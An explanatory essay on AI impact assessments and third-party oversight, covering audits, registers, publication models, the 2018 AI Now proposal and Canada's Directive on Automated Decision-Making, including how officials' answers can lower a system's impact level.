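# Publishing AI impact assessments: third-party oversight and the limits of voluntary disclosure

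## What an AI impact assessment is and who checks it

An AI impact assessment is a written analysis of the harms an AI system may cause, whom they would affect and how the organisation responsible plans to reduce them. The organisation normally completes it before using the system. The practice comes from older fields. Since 1970, US law has required a study of environmental effects before certain building projects go ahead, and city planners, privacy officers and human rights consultants use similar assessments. *Assembling Accountability* (2021), a comparison of five such practices by the New York research institute Data & Society, describes the steps they share, in which someone documents an undertaking, evaluates its possible effects on people or places, and assigns responsibility for those effects.

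European and UK data protection law already requires a related assessment, the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), before high-risk processing of personal data. The EU AI Act also requires certain organisations that use high-risk AI systems to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). High-risk systems are those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit, welfare or policing.

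### What goes into one

In a hypothetical case, a city pays benefits to 40,000 households and buys software that gives each one a fraud score. Each year, the city investigates the 800 households with the highest scores, and payments may stop during the investigation.

The city would start its assessment by describing the purpose of the score, including which decision it informs. It would also describe what it would do without the score, because assessors usually compare a project's effects with what would happen without the project. Here the alternative might be random checks and tip-offs, which also burden innocent people. The city would then identify the people affected. This includes all 40,000 households, since the software scores every one. Some people, such as those who have irregular earnings or move often, may look suspicious in the data for no good reason.

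The assessment then describes the harms. If one in four of the investigated households has broken the rules, the city investigates 600 households a year that did nothing wrong, and some of them have no rent money during the investigation. The safeguards might be a caseworker who reads the file before any payment stops, a letter explaining the decision, a quick appeal, and a regular comparison of error rates between groups. The assessment ends with the remaining risk, which is what the city still expects to go wrong when the safeguards work, and ideally names the official who accepted it.

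The figures in an impact assessment measure what happens to people only indirectly. Data & Society distinguishes an "impact", which an assessor can measure, from a harm, which a person experiences. For example, the share of innocent households that a fraud score flags is an impact, while an eviction is a harm. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), warn that organisations may choose measures that suit their own procedures but are too loosely connected to the harm. A system can also do damage while working as intended. Even a perfectly accurate fraud score might frighten eligible families out of claiming, which an accuracy test would not detect.

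### Who writes it, and when

Under the EU AI Act, the software firm is the provider of the city's score and the city is the deployer. In the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. A city that built the score itself would be both.

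Whoever creates or commissions a system usually writes the assessment, so here the city does. It can't do this well alone, because the firm knows what data it trained the software on and how the software performed in tests, while the city knows its claimants and what its caseworkers do with a high score. If the firm treats what it knows as a trade secret, the assessors have to rely on estimates and proxies, a weakness that Data & Society also found in other kinds of assessment.

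An assessment made very early may describe a system whose important features are still undecided, and one made just before launch may come too late to change anything. In its standard on AI impact assessment, the international standards body ISO (2025) advises organisations to start at the design stage, continue through deployment and monitoring, and update the document as they go.

### Audits, model cards and registers

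Several other documents look like impact assessments, and the terms for them are used loosely. According to the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, "algorithmic audit" has no settled meaning, and in a legal provision "audit" may refer to either a self-assessment or a rigorous review by independent people with access to the data.

An audit, in the usual sense, checks how a system behaves against a stated expectation. It mostly concerns a system already in use, whereas an impact assessment is largely a forecast. The Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK, in *Examining the Black Box* (2020), divide audits into two sorts. The first, a bias audit, is a narrow test of whether a tool treats groups of people differently, for instance by sex or race. The tester compares what goes into the system with what comes out, often without the owner's help. In the best-known example,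 "Gender Shades", Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran labelled photographs through three companies' face-analysis services and found that the services misclassified darker-skinned women most often. When a follow-up study repeated the test a year later, all three companies had released versions with smaller gaps between groups. But a bias audit covers only what the tester thought to test, so a tool that treats men and women alike may still treat people differently by race.

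A regulatory inspection covers the whole system, including the staff and procedures around it, and checks it against law or other norms. The inspector needs either legal powers or the organisation's cooperation. A newspaper with enough fraud scores could run a bias audit on them, but it could not tell from the scores whether caseworkers read the files.

Researchers can also compare outcomes before and after a system's launch, which can reveal effects that an assessment written beforehand could not. Stanford researchers did this in 2018 for a risk score that helps child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports to investigate. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK, the researchers found that accuracy improved moderately in the cases staff chose to investigate and fell slightly in those they screened out, with no large or consistent differences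 between racial groups.

A model card is a short document in which a developer describes what an AI model is for, how it scored on tests, and where it performs badly. A system card does the same for a whole product, including the safeguards around the model. The developer writes one card for all customers, so it will contain nothing about this city's claimants or appeals process.

A register is a public list of AI systems in use, with set fields of information on each. The entry for the fraud score might be a few lines giving its name, department, supplier and purpose. Even an entry this short tells residents that the score exists, which they need to know before they can ask to see its assessment.

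### Where the finished assessment goes

Third-party oversight means checking by people who neither made nor use the system: regulators, courts, auditors, researchers, journalists, civil society groups and the people it affects. How much they can do with an assessment depends a lot on which of four places it ends up in.

The city may simply keep the assessment on file. Its own managers and lawyers can then act on it by delaying the launch or insisting on another safeguard, but outsiders must learn that the document exists and find a legal way to get it, such as a lawsuit or a freedom of information request. Data & Society points out that companies' DPIAs and human rights assessments become public only if the company chooses. A company may well withhold one that makes it look bad.

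Sending the assessment to a regulator adds one outside reader, usually with powers to ask questions and sometimes with powers to order changes. A July 2026 amendment postponed the European Union's FRIA duties to 2 December 2027. From that date, deployers will report the results to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. Claimants then depend on the regulator to read what it receives. In some US privacy cases, regulators have obtained assessments from companies after court settlements and kept them for possible later action.

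A third route is to publish a summary, as the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in February 2022, proposed. Oduro, Moss and Metcalf (2022) explain in *Obligations to assess* that companies would have had to assess the automated systems they used for critical decisions, and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, would have put summary reports in a public repository. With a summary of the city's assessment, a journalist could discover the fraud score, find claimants to interview and press the council for answers. The summary would be less useful to a researcher. If the city discloses only that it tested the score for bias, nobody outside can tell which groups it compared or how large the gaps were.

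Outsiders can check the reasoning when they have the full text. A statistician can rework the estimate of 600 innocent households. A lawyer can show that no caseworker opened a client's file, although the city had promised that one would, and an advocacy group can name a harm that the city left out. Similarly, under US environmental law, the public can read and comment on environmental impact statements, and opponents of the Dakota Access oil pipeline won court findings that its assessment was inadequate. However, organisations usually cut some passages to protect trade secrets, privacy or security, and length and technical language can shut out lay readers even when nothing is cut.

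### Required, self-written, verified

People often run together three questions about a disclosure. Does a law require it? Who writes the content? Does anyone independent verify it?

Mandatory disclosure is information that a law requires an organisation to publish. Voluntary disclosure is information that a company publishes about its own systems without a legal duty. The organisation or an outsider can write either kind. If a law obliges the city to publish its own account of its fraud score, the disclosure is mandatory and self-written. A company that pays a consultancy for a report and then chooses to release it has made a voluntary disclosure written by someone else. The first three cases below come from Data & Society, and the model card is included for comparison.

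| Document | Does a law require publication? | Who writes it? | Who outside checks it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US federal agency's privacy impact assessment | Yes | The agency | Nobody as a matter of course |
| Environmental impact statement for gas wells in Wyoming, 2014 | Yes | Consultants working for the gas company | The federal agency that issues the permit, and anyone who sends in comments |
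| Facebook's human rights assessment on Myanmar, 2018 | No | A consultancy working for Facebook | Nobody with power over Facebook |
| An AI developer's model card | Usually not | The developer | Usually nobody |

Independent verification means that someone the disclosing organisation does not control checks whether its disclosure is true. Hiring an outside author is not enough by itself, because a consultancy that wants more work has reason to please its client. In Wyoming, the consultants worked for the gas company, Anadarko, but the Bureau of Land Management, which manages federal land, had to evaluate their statement before it could grant a permit. Facebook's consultants, by contrast, reported to Facebook. To verify the assessment of the fraud score, a state auditor might obtain the raw scores and recalculate the error rates, since reading the assessment and finding it plausible would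 not be enough.

### Answering to someone

Accountability is missing, because the city does not have to act if someone reads an assessment, or even proves it wrong. The word "accountability" often means little more than good behaviour. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, gave it a narrower sense that many writers on AI have adopted. He treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a person, such as a minister or a journalist, or a body, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office.

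Suppose the forum for the fraud score is a committee of the city council. The welfare department sends it the assessment and explains why it thinks 600 needless investigations a year are acceptable. Committee members ask why nobody compared error rates by nationality. They then approve or condemn the score, and if they condemn it, they can cut its funding. Without that power, on Bovens's account, the exchange would be only a "non-committal provision of information". The committee need not punish anyone, as long as it could. The consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and another body can impose them. For example, an ombudsman who cannot give orders may report to a parliament that can.

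Publication alone is therefore not accountability. Open information gives forums material to examine, but it does not ensure that any particular forum will examine it. For impact assessments, Metcalf and colleagues also call for a forum that can order changes to the system or provide a remedy for harm. They observe that a company that commissions a human rights assessment of itself, and then decides which findings to act on, is both actor and forum. Data & Society, whose report shares authors with the Metcalf paper, concludes that voluntary commitments to auditing and transparency do not constitute accountability.

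That goes further than the definition it starts from. Bovens accepts that an actor may impose the obligation on itself, such as through voluntary audits, and counts bad publicity among the consequences. In an earlier handbook chapter, Bovens (2005), even the general public can be the forum for public managers, although in the 2007 article the explanation must be directed at a specific forum. Defenders of voluntary human rights assessments similarly argue that the public can censure or boycott a company that behaves badly. This argument has some force where customers can leave, but very little for the fraud score, because a family on benefits cannot take its claim to another city hall and would need a court, a regulator or the council to act on its behalf.

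## The 2018 proposal to publish assessments, and the arguments for and against

In 2018, few US public agencies had an explicit duty to disclose the automated systems they used, and residents relied on journalists, researchers and records requests to find out about them. That April the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, proposed in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) that each agency write an assessment of every such system, publish it before committing to the system, and give the public a way to challenge it.

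### How the procedure would work

The pre-acquisition review takes place before the agency signs a contract, so residents and councillors would hear about the city's fraud score while the welfare department could still decide not to buy it. But a rule tied only to purchasing would miss some systems. The data company Palantir gave its analytics software to the New Orleans police for free, which made it less visible to the city council. Police in New York and Los Angeles have bought surveillance technology with money from private foundations. Reisman and colleagues therefore want an assessment before any system goes into use, however the agency obtained it. The timing of publication matters. New Orleans let its Palantir contract expire in 2018 after press reports exposed it, but the licence agreement dated from 2012.

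For the public notice, the agency first publishes its definition of an "automated decision system", which determines which systems the public hears about. Officials have to assess even a spell-checker if the definition is too broad, but can leave out the software that assigns children to schools if it is too narrow. An agency that believes it has no such systems must still publish its definition so that outsiders can judge whether it is reasonable. The agency then lists the systems it uses or plans to use, with the purpose, reach, internal rules and timetable of each.

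In the self-assessment, officials look for inaccuracy, bias and harm to particular communities, and explain how they will deal with what they find. They publish enough detail for researchers to scrutinise, a non-technical summary, and a plan for letting outside researchers examine the system soon after launch, for example within six months.

A comment period follows, and it needs the full text, since a summary would not show which groups the city forgot to test for.

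Officials could disregard the comments, so the procedure adds a due process challenge. Members of the public could complain to an oversight body, or go to court if the agency still refused to fix the problem. They might argue that the agency had left a system off its list, accepted a vendor's sweeping claim of trade secrecy, or overlooked a serious concern. The published assessment would be their main evidence. A successful challenge could stop the agency from using the system. This part of the proposal comes closest to accountability in Bovens's sense, because the agency may face consequences.

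Agencies would renew their assessments on a schedule, perhaps every two years, with new comment and challenge periods. A light update would be enough if little had changed. At each renewal, readers could compare the agency's earlier forecast with what had happened since, provided the old version was still available.

### The environmental model

Much of the AI Now proposal comes from the US National Environmental Policy Act. *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Selbst, 2021) groups it with other proposals based on that law, including an earlier one of Selbst's own. Under the environmental rules in force in 2018, an agency planning a major project had to examine the reasonable alternatives, publish a draft statement, take comments and respond to them in the final version. Private companies came under the same rules when their projects needed federal money or a federal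 permit.

Reisman and colleagues contrast their procedure with the European DPIA, which organisations can keep private and which has no built-in review by outside researchers. They write that impact statements under the environmental law have not solved environmental degradation, but that observers credit them with making federal agencies more sensitive to environmental values and with informing the public.

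The law also has a weakness as a model. Congress wrote ambitious environmental goals into the Act, but the Supreme Court held in 1980 that its requirements were essentially procedural. Selbst explains that an agency may cause environmental damage as long as it has properly described that damage first. The statements also grew longer, some reaching a thousand pages. The AI Now proposal is more demanding on paper, because it would let the public block a system that "fails to benefit affected communities". A legislature would probably have to spell out that power in detail, or courts might again check only whether the agency had followed the required steps.

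### What publication is supposed to achieve

The simplest argument for publication is that outsiders catch errors and omissions, because people who live with a project often know things its planners don't. In Corpus Christi, Texas, a highway assessment failed to anticipate that the road would further segregate a historically Black neighbourhood, and residents later won a settlement worth millions of dollars, according to Reisman and colleagues. But publication doesn't guarantee a correction, since this omission survived even though environmental assessments normally go through public comment. Correcting errors this way requires a text detailed enough to reveal what is missing, a reader who knows what to look for, and officials willing to change the plan. Where officials refuse, litigation can still improve later assessments. Data & Society describes how decades of costly lawsuits settled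 what an adequate environmental assessment must contain.

Publication also commits an organisation to statements that others can test. If the city writes that its score wrongly flags men and women at the same rate, a researcher with the data can check the claim. If it is false, a regulator or court may be able to act. This works only if the statements are specific enough to be proved false and the law penalises false ones. Selbst notes that the Federal Trade Commission could hold companies to promises they make voluntarily, but thinks industry could too easily capture such a scheme.

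Sometimes keeping a record matters more than publishing it. In US employment law, a discrimination case over a hiring algorithm may depend on whether the employer could have used a less discriminatory one. Selbst argues that to decide this, a court needs to know which training data and measures of a "good employee" the employer considered, and why it rejected those it did not use. Employers currently have little incentive to write this down. Because a court can order an employer to hand over an unpublished record, publication would mainly help rejected applicants decide whether to sue.

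That applicant first has to know that an algorithm was involved. Telling affected people that there is something to contest may be the most basic benefit of publication, and it requires the least detail. Without a list of systems, even experts struggle to ask the right questions. Students at the University of Maryland sent records requests to all fifty states about algorithms that predict reoffending, and sometimes had to explain to records officials what such algorithms were. But notice helps only people who have somewhere to take a complaint. *Taking Algorithms to Courts*, a 2023 conference paper, argues that courts do not recognise many algorithmic harms as injuries they can rule on. It suggests that impact assessments could support challenges if the law gave the public both access to the documents and standing to sue.

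Regulators could benefit too. A small regulator can't investigate every system, but advocacy groups and journalists who read the assessments can tell it where to look. Selbst cites specialists in social impact assessment who found that, where regulators have little capacity, companies tend to produce assessments that barely meet the minimum. Outside groups can also monitor the regulator. In the early 1990s Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued for giving public interest groups a formal place alongside the regulator and the company, to make it harder for the two to reach a cosy arrangement. All this assumes that the groups have money and expertise, and that the regulator follows up on what they report.

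Finally, authors may take more care if they expect critics to read their work. The environmental record gives this some support, since federal agencies became more attentive. But the law combined publication with the threat of lawsuits, so it's hard to know how much publication would have achieved alone. Authors may also put their extra care into making the document harder to criticise.

### Trade secrets, gaming and missing readers

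Vendors may argue that an assessment would reveal trade secrets. Reisman and colleagues accept that parts of a system can have commercial value, but doubt that trade secrecy covers its existence, its purpose or the results of the agency's own assessment. They also point out that, before signing a contract, an agency can require vendors to give up secrecy over testing, validation and unequal effects on different groups, and buy from someone else if they refuse. This is a good answer for public agencies that have several vendors to choose from, but it helps less with a bank that builds its own credit model, because no public buyer can insist on a waiver. Selbst agrees that publication raises intellectual property problems for private companies that it does not raise for governments.

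Another worry is that people who know how a system works will learn to fool it. The AI Now proposal discusses trade secrecy but does not discuss gaming separately, which is a gap in a framework meant to cover policing. For the fraud score, a reasonable reply is that only some details are dangerous to publish. A dishonest claimant could use the list of warning signs and the cut-off score, but would gain very little from learning how many innocent households the city investigates, which groups it compared, or how to appeal.

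Agencies may also publish assessments that nobody is able to review. Formal comment periods favour people with technical and legal training, which many community groups lack. Data & Society adds that vulnerable people may be unable to take part without personal sacrifice. Reisman and colleagues worry that outside review could become "an unfunded tax on researchers" and on the communities they work with. They suggest setting money aside to pay outside auditors, or funding an independent oversight body similar to an inspector general's office.

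This objection is more serious than the other two, because most of the benefits of publication depend on someone reading the assessment closely. One capable reader may be enough, since all 40,000 households benefit if a statistician finds an error in the city's calculations. But with thousands of assessments and no paid readers, most errors would probably go unnoticed.

### Candour and box-ticking

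Some critics expect assessments to be less honest if they are published, and others expect any assessment to become a form that staff fill in and forget. Selbst discusses both problems in an analysis of private companies. Only the company knows enough about its system to assess it, so the law has to rely partly on the company's cooperation. In Selbst's account, an assessment duty should make developers think about harm before they build and leave a record of their decisions that can later support accountability and better policy.

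Selbst expects the duty to achieve the first goal only in companies that feel some social obligation. Selbst draws on Lauren Edelman's research into how US employers responded to anti-discrimination law. The law was vague, so companies decided for themselves what compliance meant and created diversity offices and training programmes that suited their business. Judges then began to treat these structures as evidence of compliance, even where the workplace was no fairer. An assessment law could have the same result, because systems differ so much that it has to leave companies some discretion. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (Watkins, Moss and colleagues, 2021) reports that critics already say impact assessments in several fields provide "the mere veneer of accountability".

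Selbst replies that the law should set concrete minimum standards and leave discretion only above them. The form of the questions also matters. A company asked whether it uses personal data can answer "yes" and reveal almost nothing. If it has to explain why it chose each dataset and what effects it expected, investigators can go back to those reasons when something goes wrong. AI Now relies more on the due process challenge to prevent box-ticking.

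Selbst is torn over whether companies should publish their assessments or file them confidentially with a regulator. Companies that must publish may write vaguely to protect themselves from competitors and critics. They may tell a regulator more in confidence, but without public scrutiny the regulator is more likely to end up serving the industry. Selbst would choose whichever arrangement gets companies to complete the assessment properly, and suggests that regulators could publish reports based on confidential filings.

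Selbst still thinks the second goal could make an assessment law worthwhile "regardless of organizations' motivations", because policymakers can learn from many imperfect records. That seems right when companies leave out different things, but more doubtful when they all leave out the same embarrassing thing, such as a test that every company ran and failed. The candour objection also has a practical limit. A confidential assessment may be franker than a public one, but outsiders can't know whether it is and would have to trust the regulator's view of it.

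### Who decides what counts as an impact

Even a candid assessment covers only what the assessor chose to measure. Data & Society argues that people with different amounts of power decide which effects count as impacts, and in doing so also decide who is responsible for them.

One of its examples comes from Menlo Park, California, where in 2016 the city council had to decide whether to allow a large development. Its consultants put schools, street safety and jobs on a single scale by estimating their effect on the city's budget. The city posted the report on its website, where anyone could check the sums. But a resident worried about something outside the budget would have found no error to correct, because the calculation could be accurate and still omit that concern. If the council decided badly, residents could only vote against its members at the next election.

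The alternatives an assessment considers can matter as much as the measure it uses. Data & Society cites studies of environmental assessments for hazardous facilities in which the assessors had not properly considered other sites, which made sites near minority neighbourhoods look like the only workable ones. Selbst makes a similar point with a satirical paper by Os Keyes and colleagues, who applied standard checks for fairness, accountability and transparency to an algorithm that selects elderly people to be turned into food. The checks covered how the algorithm selected people, but not whether anyone should be turned into food at all.

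Publication helps somewhat, because readers can see which measures and alternatives the assessor chose. But a comment period held after those choices comes late, and commenters who object to the whole project may end up arguing about error rates. Data & Society therefore recommends involving a wide range of people in designing the assessment process. It also recommends keeping the measured impacts as close as possible to the harms people experience, and recognising participants' work, in some cases with pay.

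### Partial publication

Several designs fall between secrecy and full publication, and the most common is a public summary. Selbst notes that official European guidance recommends publishing a summary of a DPIA but does not require it. The organisation normally chooses what the summary includes. A regulator could write it instead, which would take that choice away from the organisation, but the regulator would need staff with time to read the full assessments.

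Publishing the full text with some passages redacted preserves much more of the reasoning. Its value depends on who chooses the redactions and whether anyone can dispute them. The AI Now proposal implies a sensible starting point: the system's existence, purpose and assessment results always stay public, and people can challenge a vendor's broader claims to secrecy. A legislature could add a narrow exception for details that would help people cheat, such as the fraud score's cut-off.

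The third design gives vetted researchers access to the system or its data. Reisman and colleagues propose this in addition to publication. Researchers often would not need the source code, but agencies would probably have to provide training data or records of past decisions, which can reveal patterns that no individual case shows. For example, an explanation of one police stop in New York would not have revealed that over 80 per cent of those stopped under the city's "stop and frisk" policy were Black or Latino men. EU law now provides for vetted access to data from the largest online platforms, and the AI Now Institute describes a December 2022 US bill with a similar aim, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act.

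Whoever vets the researchers can keep critics out. To limit this, the AI Now proposal includes a public log of who received access and why, a right for affected communities to suggest researchers, and open publication of the findings, after a delay if necessary. Even with these safeguards, research takes time, and a family whose benefits have stopped needs a document its lawyer can use now.

The strongest approach for a public agency is probably to publish the full assessment, with only narrow redactions that others can challenge, and to give researchers access to the underlying data. The assessment would show what officials considered and promised, and researchers could use the data to check whether the system behaves as officials described. A summary alone would do neither well. It is less clear that private companies should have to do the same, because they have stronger claims to secrecy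 and more ways to respond with vague documents.

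## Canada: government departments must publish their assessments

Canada's federal departments have had to publish impact assessments for new automated systems since April 2020, two years after the AI Now proposal. They must do so under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, an internal order of the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration. The directive is not an Act of Parliament and does not provide a period for public comment.

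Jane Philpott, the minister responsible, launched the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* in March 2019 to make departments' use of AI transparent and accountable, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's press release, *Ensuring responsible use of artificial intelligence to improve government services for Canadians* (2019). The Secretariat maintains the directive and oversees compliance with it. The 2023 text of the directive also aims for more efficient, accurate and consistent decisions. So the government wanted departments to automate, but under conditions that were stricter for riskier systems.

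### Which systems need an assessment

The directive binds about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, last updated in June 2025. It covers any system that makes or supports an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Examples include decisions on benefits, entry to Canada and public service jobs. A system that gives an officer a score or summary to read beforehand is covered even if the officer makes the final decision. The directive also covers systems that don't use AI, such as scoring rules that staff wrote by hand, if they replace or assist an official's judgement.

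The directive excludes some software, such as spam filters and chatbots that direct people to a web page, but other gaps matter more. It doesn't apply to the Canada Revenue Agency (the tax authority) or the armed forces. It also excludes national security systems, although the guide urges departments to follow as many of the rules as they safely can. A system that a department built or bought before April 2020 is exempt until the department significantly modifies it, and routine retraining doesn't count as a modification. Departments can also ask an internal review board for an exception.

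The directive does not apply to private companies. If a Canadian bank used the fraud score from the earlier example on its own customers, the directive would not require it to publish anything. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bureaucratic Silences* that the AI and Data Act, a bill that would have regulated private-sector AI, has stalled. The directive does indirectly affect companies that sell to the government. Under the 2023 text, a department that licenses proprietary software must make sure the government can test it, and can let outside parties audit it, when an investigation or court case requires this.

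### From answers to an impact level

The assessment is an online questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the official instructions as of May 2026, lists 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the steps a department takes to reduce the risk. An earlier version, still described in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions.

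The risk answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points. Up to 55 of these come from questions about data and up to 52 from questions about effects on people, together almost two thirds of the total. The mitigation answers add up to at most 77 points, for measures such as consulting affected groups, checking data quality, keeping an audit trail and offering an appeal.

If the department earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points, it deducts 15 per cent from the raw impact score. Otherwise, the mitigation points have no effect. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four impact levels applies, and the level determines many of the department's duties. The table lists the main duties from the 2023 text.

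| Impact level | Score | Peer review | Who makes the final decision | Who must approve the launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (little or none) | 0–25% | None | The system can | No special approval |
| II (moderate) | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system can | No special approval |
| III (high) | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human must | The deputy head, the department's top official |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | At least two experts | A human must | The Treasury Board |

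The government amended the directive in June 2025, after consulting on draft wording in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The draft kept the same pattern for peer review and human decisions, and added approval by an assistant deputy minister at the two lower levels.

### How one answer can change the level

Suppose a federal department, rather than a city, wants to use the fraud score on its 40,000 households. Its risk answers score 92 of 169 points (54 per cent), and its mitigation answers score 60 of 77 (78 per cent). The mitigation score is just under the threshold for a deduction from the risk score, so the system is at Level III. A human has to make the final decision before any payment stops, and the deputy head has to approve the launch.

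The official filling in the form could change one mitigation answer to say that the system will keep a fuller audit trail. If that answer is worth two points, about the average for a mitigation question, the mitigation score rises to 62, or 81 per cent. The department can then deduct 15 per cent from 92, which lowers the fraud score to 78.2 points, or 46 per cent, and puts it at Level II. At that level, the software could stop a family's payments without a caseworker opening the file, and the deputy head would not have to approve anything.

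An audit trail is useful, but it is a poor substitute for a caseworker. The problem arises because a system gets no deduction from its raw score until it has 62 mitigation points, when it gets the full deduction. Any system with a raw score between roughly 87 and 99 can drop from Level III to Level II this way. The deduction also moves a system with a raw score of 48 from Level II to Level I, where it needs no peer review.

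Risk answers can have the same effect. The official instructions tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is a cautious rule for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but on risk questions a department that never looked into a problem may score lower than one that looked and found it. If a system has a raw score of 88 and no deduction, "unknown" answers that lower the score by four points would move it from Level III to Level II.

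Staff can also use the web version of the form, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, as many times as they need, and they only have to publish the final results. Repeated use helps a team see early which safeguards its design will need, but it could also let a department choose answers that produce a lower level. This doesn't prove that departments do so, though readers couldn't tell from the final score alone. There are some checks, since departments must consult their lawyers, privacy officials review the document before publication, and the department may have to produce evidence for its answers on request.

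### What departments publish, and when

A department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again shortly before launch. It must publish the second version on the Open Government Portal, in English and French, before the system goes into use. AI Now wanted publication before an agency committed to a system, but a Canadian department may already have paid for the software by the time outsiders read about it.

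Under the 2023 text, the department must also publish information on how well the system meets its objectives and a general explanation of how it reaches common results. For systems at Level II or above, the department must tell people that a system is involved in the decision. People can challenge a decision about themselves through whatever appeal process already exists. They have no procedure for challenging the assessment itself, though the AI Now proposal would have given them one.

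Peer review is the closest the directive comes to independent verification. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, every system at Level II or above needs a peer review, and the department selects the reviewers. Under the 2023 text, reviewers can be academics, researchers from a non-governmental organisation, experts from another public body or a paid contractor. The department must publish the full review or a plain-language summary before the system launches. Peer review brings in expertise, although a paid contractor is less independent than a university professor.

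The consequences of not complying are vague. Under the 2023 text, they could include any measure against institutions or individuals that the Financial Administration Act allows and the Treasury Board considers appropriate. The directive itself gives no enforcement role to a court, an outside regulator or the people affected, so a department that fails to publish answers to other parts of the same government.

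### Changes since 2019

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat reviews the Directive on Automated Decision Making about every two years. For the third review, in 2022, it consulted more than 30 groups, including universities, civil society organisations and the Canadian Human Rights Commission. Its *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, which gives the views of its policy staff, listed peer review and the timing of publication among the problems to address. Amendments in April 2023 widened the directive's scope and added measures on bias testing, explanation and peer review. The amended directive requires departments to release both the assessment and the peer review before launch.

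The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) set out to "increase and verify" compliance, which suggests that the Secretariat was not satisfied with what it could see. The review proposed that an assistant deputy minister approve each assessment and sign a report confirming that the system meets the directive before it goes into use. The Secretariat would publish an annual summary of these reports. The review also proposed ending the exemption for Parliament's watchdogs, such as the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner. Another proposal would have loosened the directive by dropping the duty to release source code that the government owns.

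The amendments of June 2025 strengthened senior officials' accountability and the rules on testing and monitoring, according to the Government of Canada's official timeline, *Progress on AI in government*. The questionnaire gained more detailed questions and more room to explain effects and safeguards. These changes partly address Selbst's complaint that yes-or-no questions reveal almost nothing. Outsiders had some influence on the government's peer review guide, published in January 2025. The University of Ottawa reports that a paper by two of its academics, Jason Millar and Kelly Bronson, was a major reference for the guide.

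### How many assessments are public

There seems to be no official count of published assessments to compare with the number of systems that need one. The best available figure comes from an earlier study, cited by Das and colleagues, which found public government assessments for only 4 per cent of 303 automated tools, or about a dozen. Some of the missing assessments may not be breaches, because the tools may have predated the directive or played no part in decisions about people.

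In November 2025 the government published its first register of AI systems across federal institutions, with 409 entries from 42 organisations. About 39 per cent of the systems were in use and 44 per cent were in development. The government described the register as an early version for gathering feedback. It compiled the entries from existing material, including published assessments, answers to parliamentary questions and responses to access to information requests. The register is easier to search than the scattered originals, but a system missing from all those sources could easily be missing from the register too.

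The 409 entries can't be the denominator either, because the register includes translation and search tools that need no assessment and may leave out simple rule-based systems that the directive covers.

### What the register leaves out

Das and colleagues, all at the University of Toronto, analysed the complete register in an April 2026 paper. They counted what the entries contained, then coded the descriptions using a framework for public-sector algorithms that covers data and predictions, office procedures, and staff judgement. They studied only the register and did not test the systems. The coding involved interpretation, and they settled disagreements by discussion without calculating how often they had agreed.

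The entries are most informative about the technology and who supplied it. Departments had built 43 per cent of the systems and bought 38 per cent from vendors, including 46 systems from Microsoft. About 21 per cent of the systems used personal information, while 24 per cent of entries did not specify what data the system used. In many descriptions, departments said the systems would speed up work or reduce backlogs.

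The register's entries contain much less about what happens when a system is wrong. Many don't mention uncertainty, even for tasks such as classifying or summarising documents, where some errors are inevitable. Few explain how staff learn to interpret the results. The paper's most worrying example is a border agency tool called Fuzzy Search, which draws on 28 banks of personal information to produce ranked matches and security flags on travellers. The register has almost nothing on how officers review those flags, so a traveller who is stopped can't learn whether a flag is a hint or automatically triggers a search.

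The researchers also found that 86 per cent of the systems were for government employees to use. This figure is easy to misread because it covers both office chatbots that affect only staff and tools for border officers, which can seriously affect the public.

Some systems don't appear in the register under any recognisable name. The immigration department uses software called Chinook to process applications for visitor visas and for study and work permits, and critics have raised concerns about it for years. Das and colleagues could not find it in the register, and could not tell whether officials had left it out or listed it under another name. Either way, an applicant who searches for "Chinook" will find nothing. Das and colleagues also note that few entries came with a completed impact assessment.

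The authors conclude that the register offers "visibility without contestability". That is fair for Fuzzy Search, but it seems harsh for a first version in which many entries describe routine office software. The more practical criticism is that a department could fill in the form properly without explaining how an officer checks a result or how a person can object to it. The fields that the paper lists cover a system's name, users, status, capabilities, data, results and supplier.

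### Similar gaps in Germany

Canada is not unusual in this. Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026), in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, examined two German platforms that publish information about AI systems, Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten and Plattform Lernende Systeme. Germany has no federal register, so the researchers turned the goals of a detailed 2025 proposal for one into a checklist and compared the platforms with it. They found several gaps, especially in the documentation of training data and risk assessments.

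The comparison is somewhat unfair to the platforms, because neither was designed as a full public register. But since nobody has to report to them, the German result is useful for judging voluntary arrangements. The 2025 proposal had already noted that the same application sometimes appears on several German platforms under different names or with conflicting descriptions. Readers can't rely on a missing entry either, because the agency may have chosen not to submit one.

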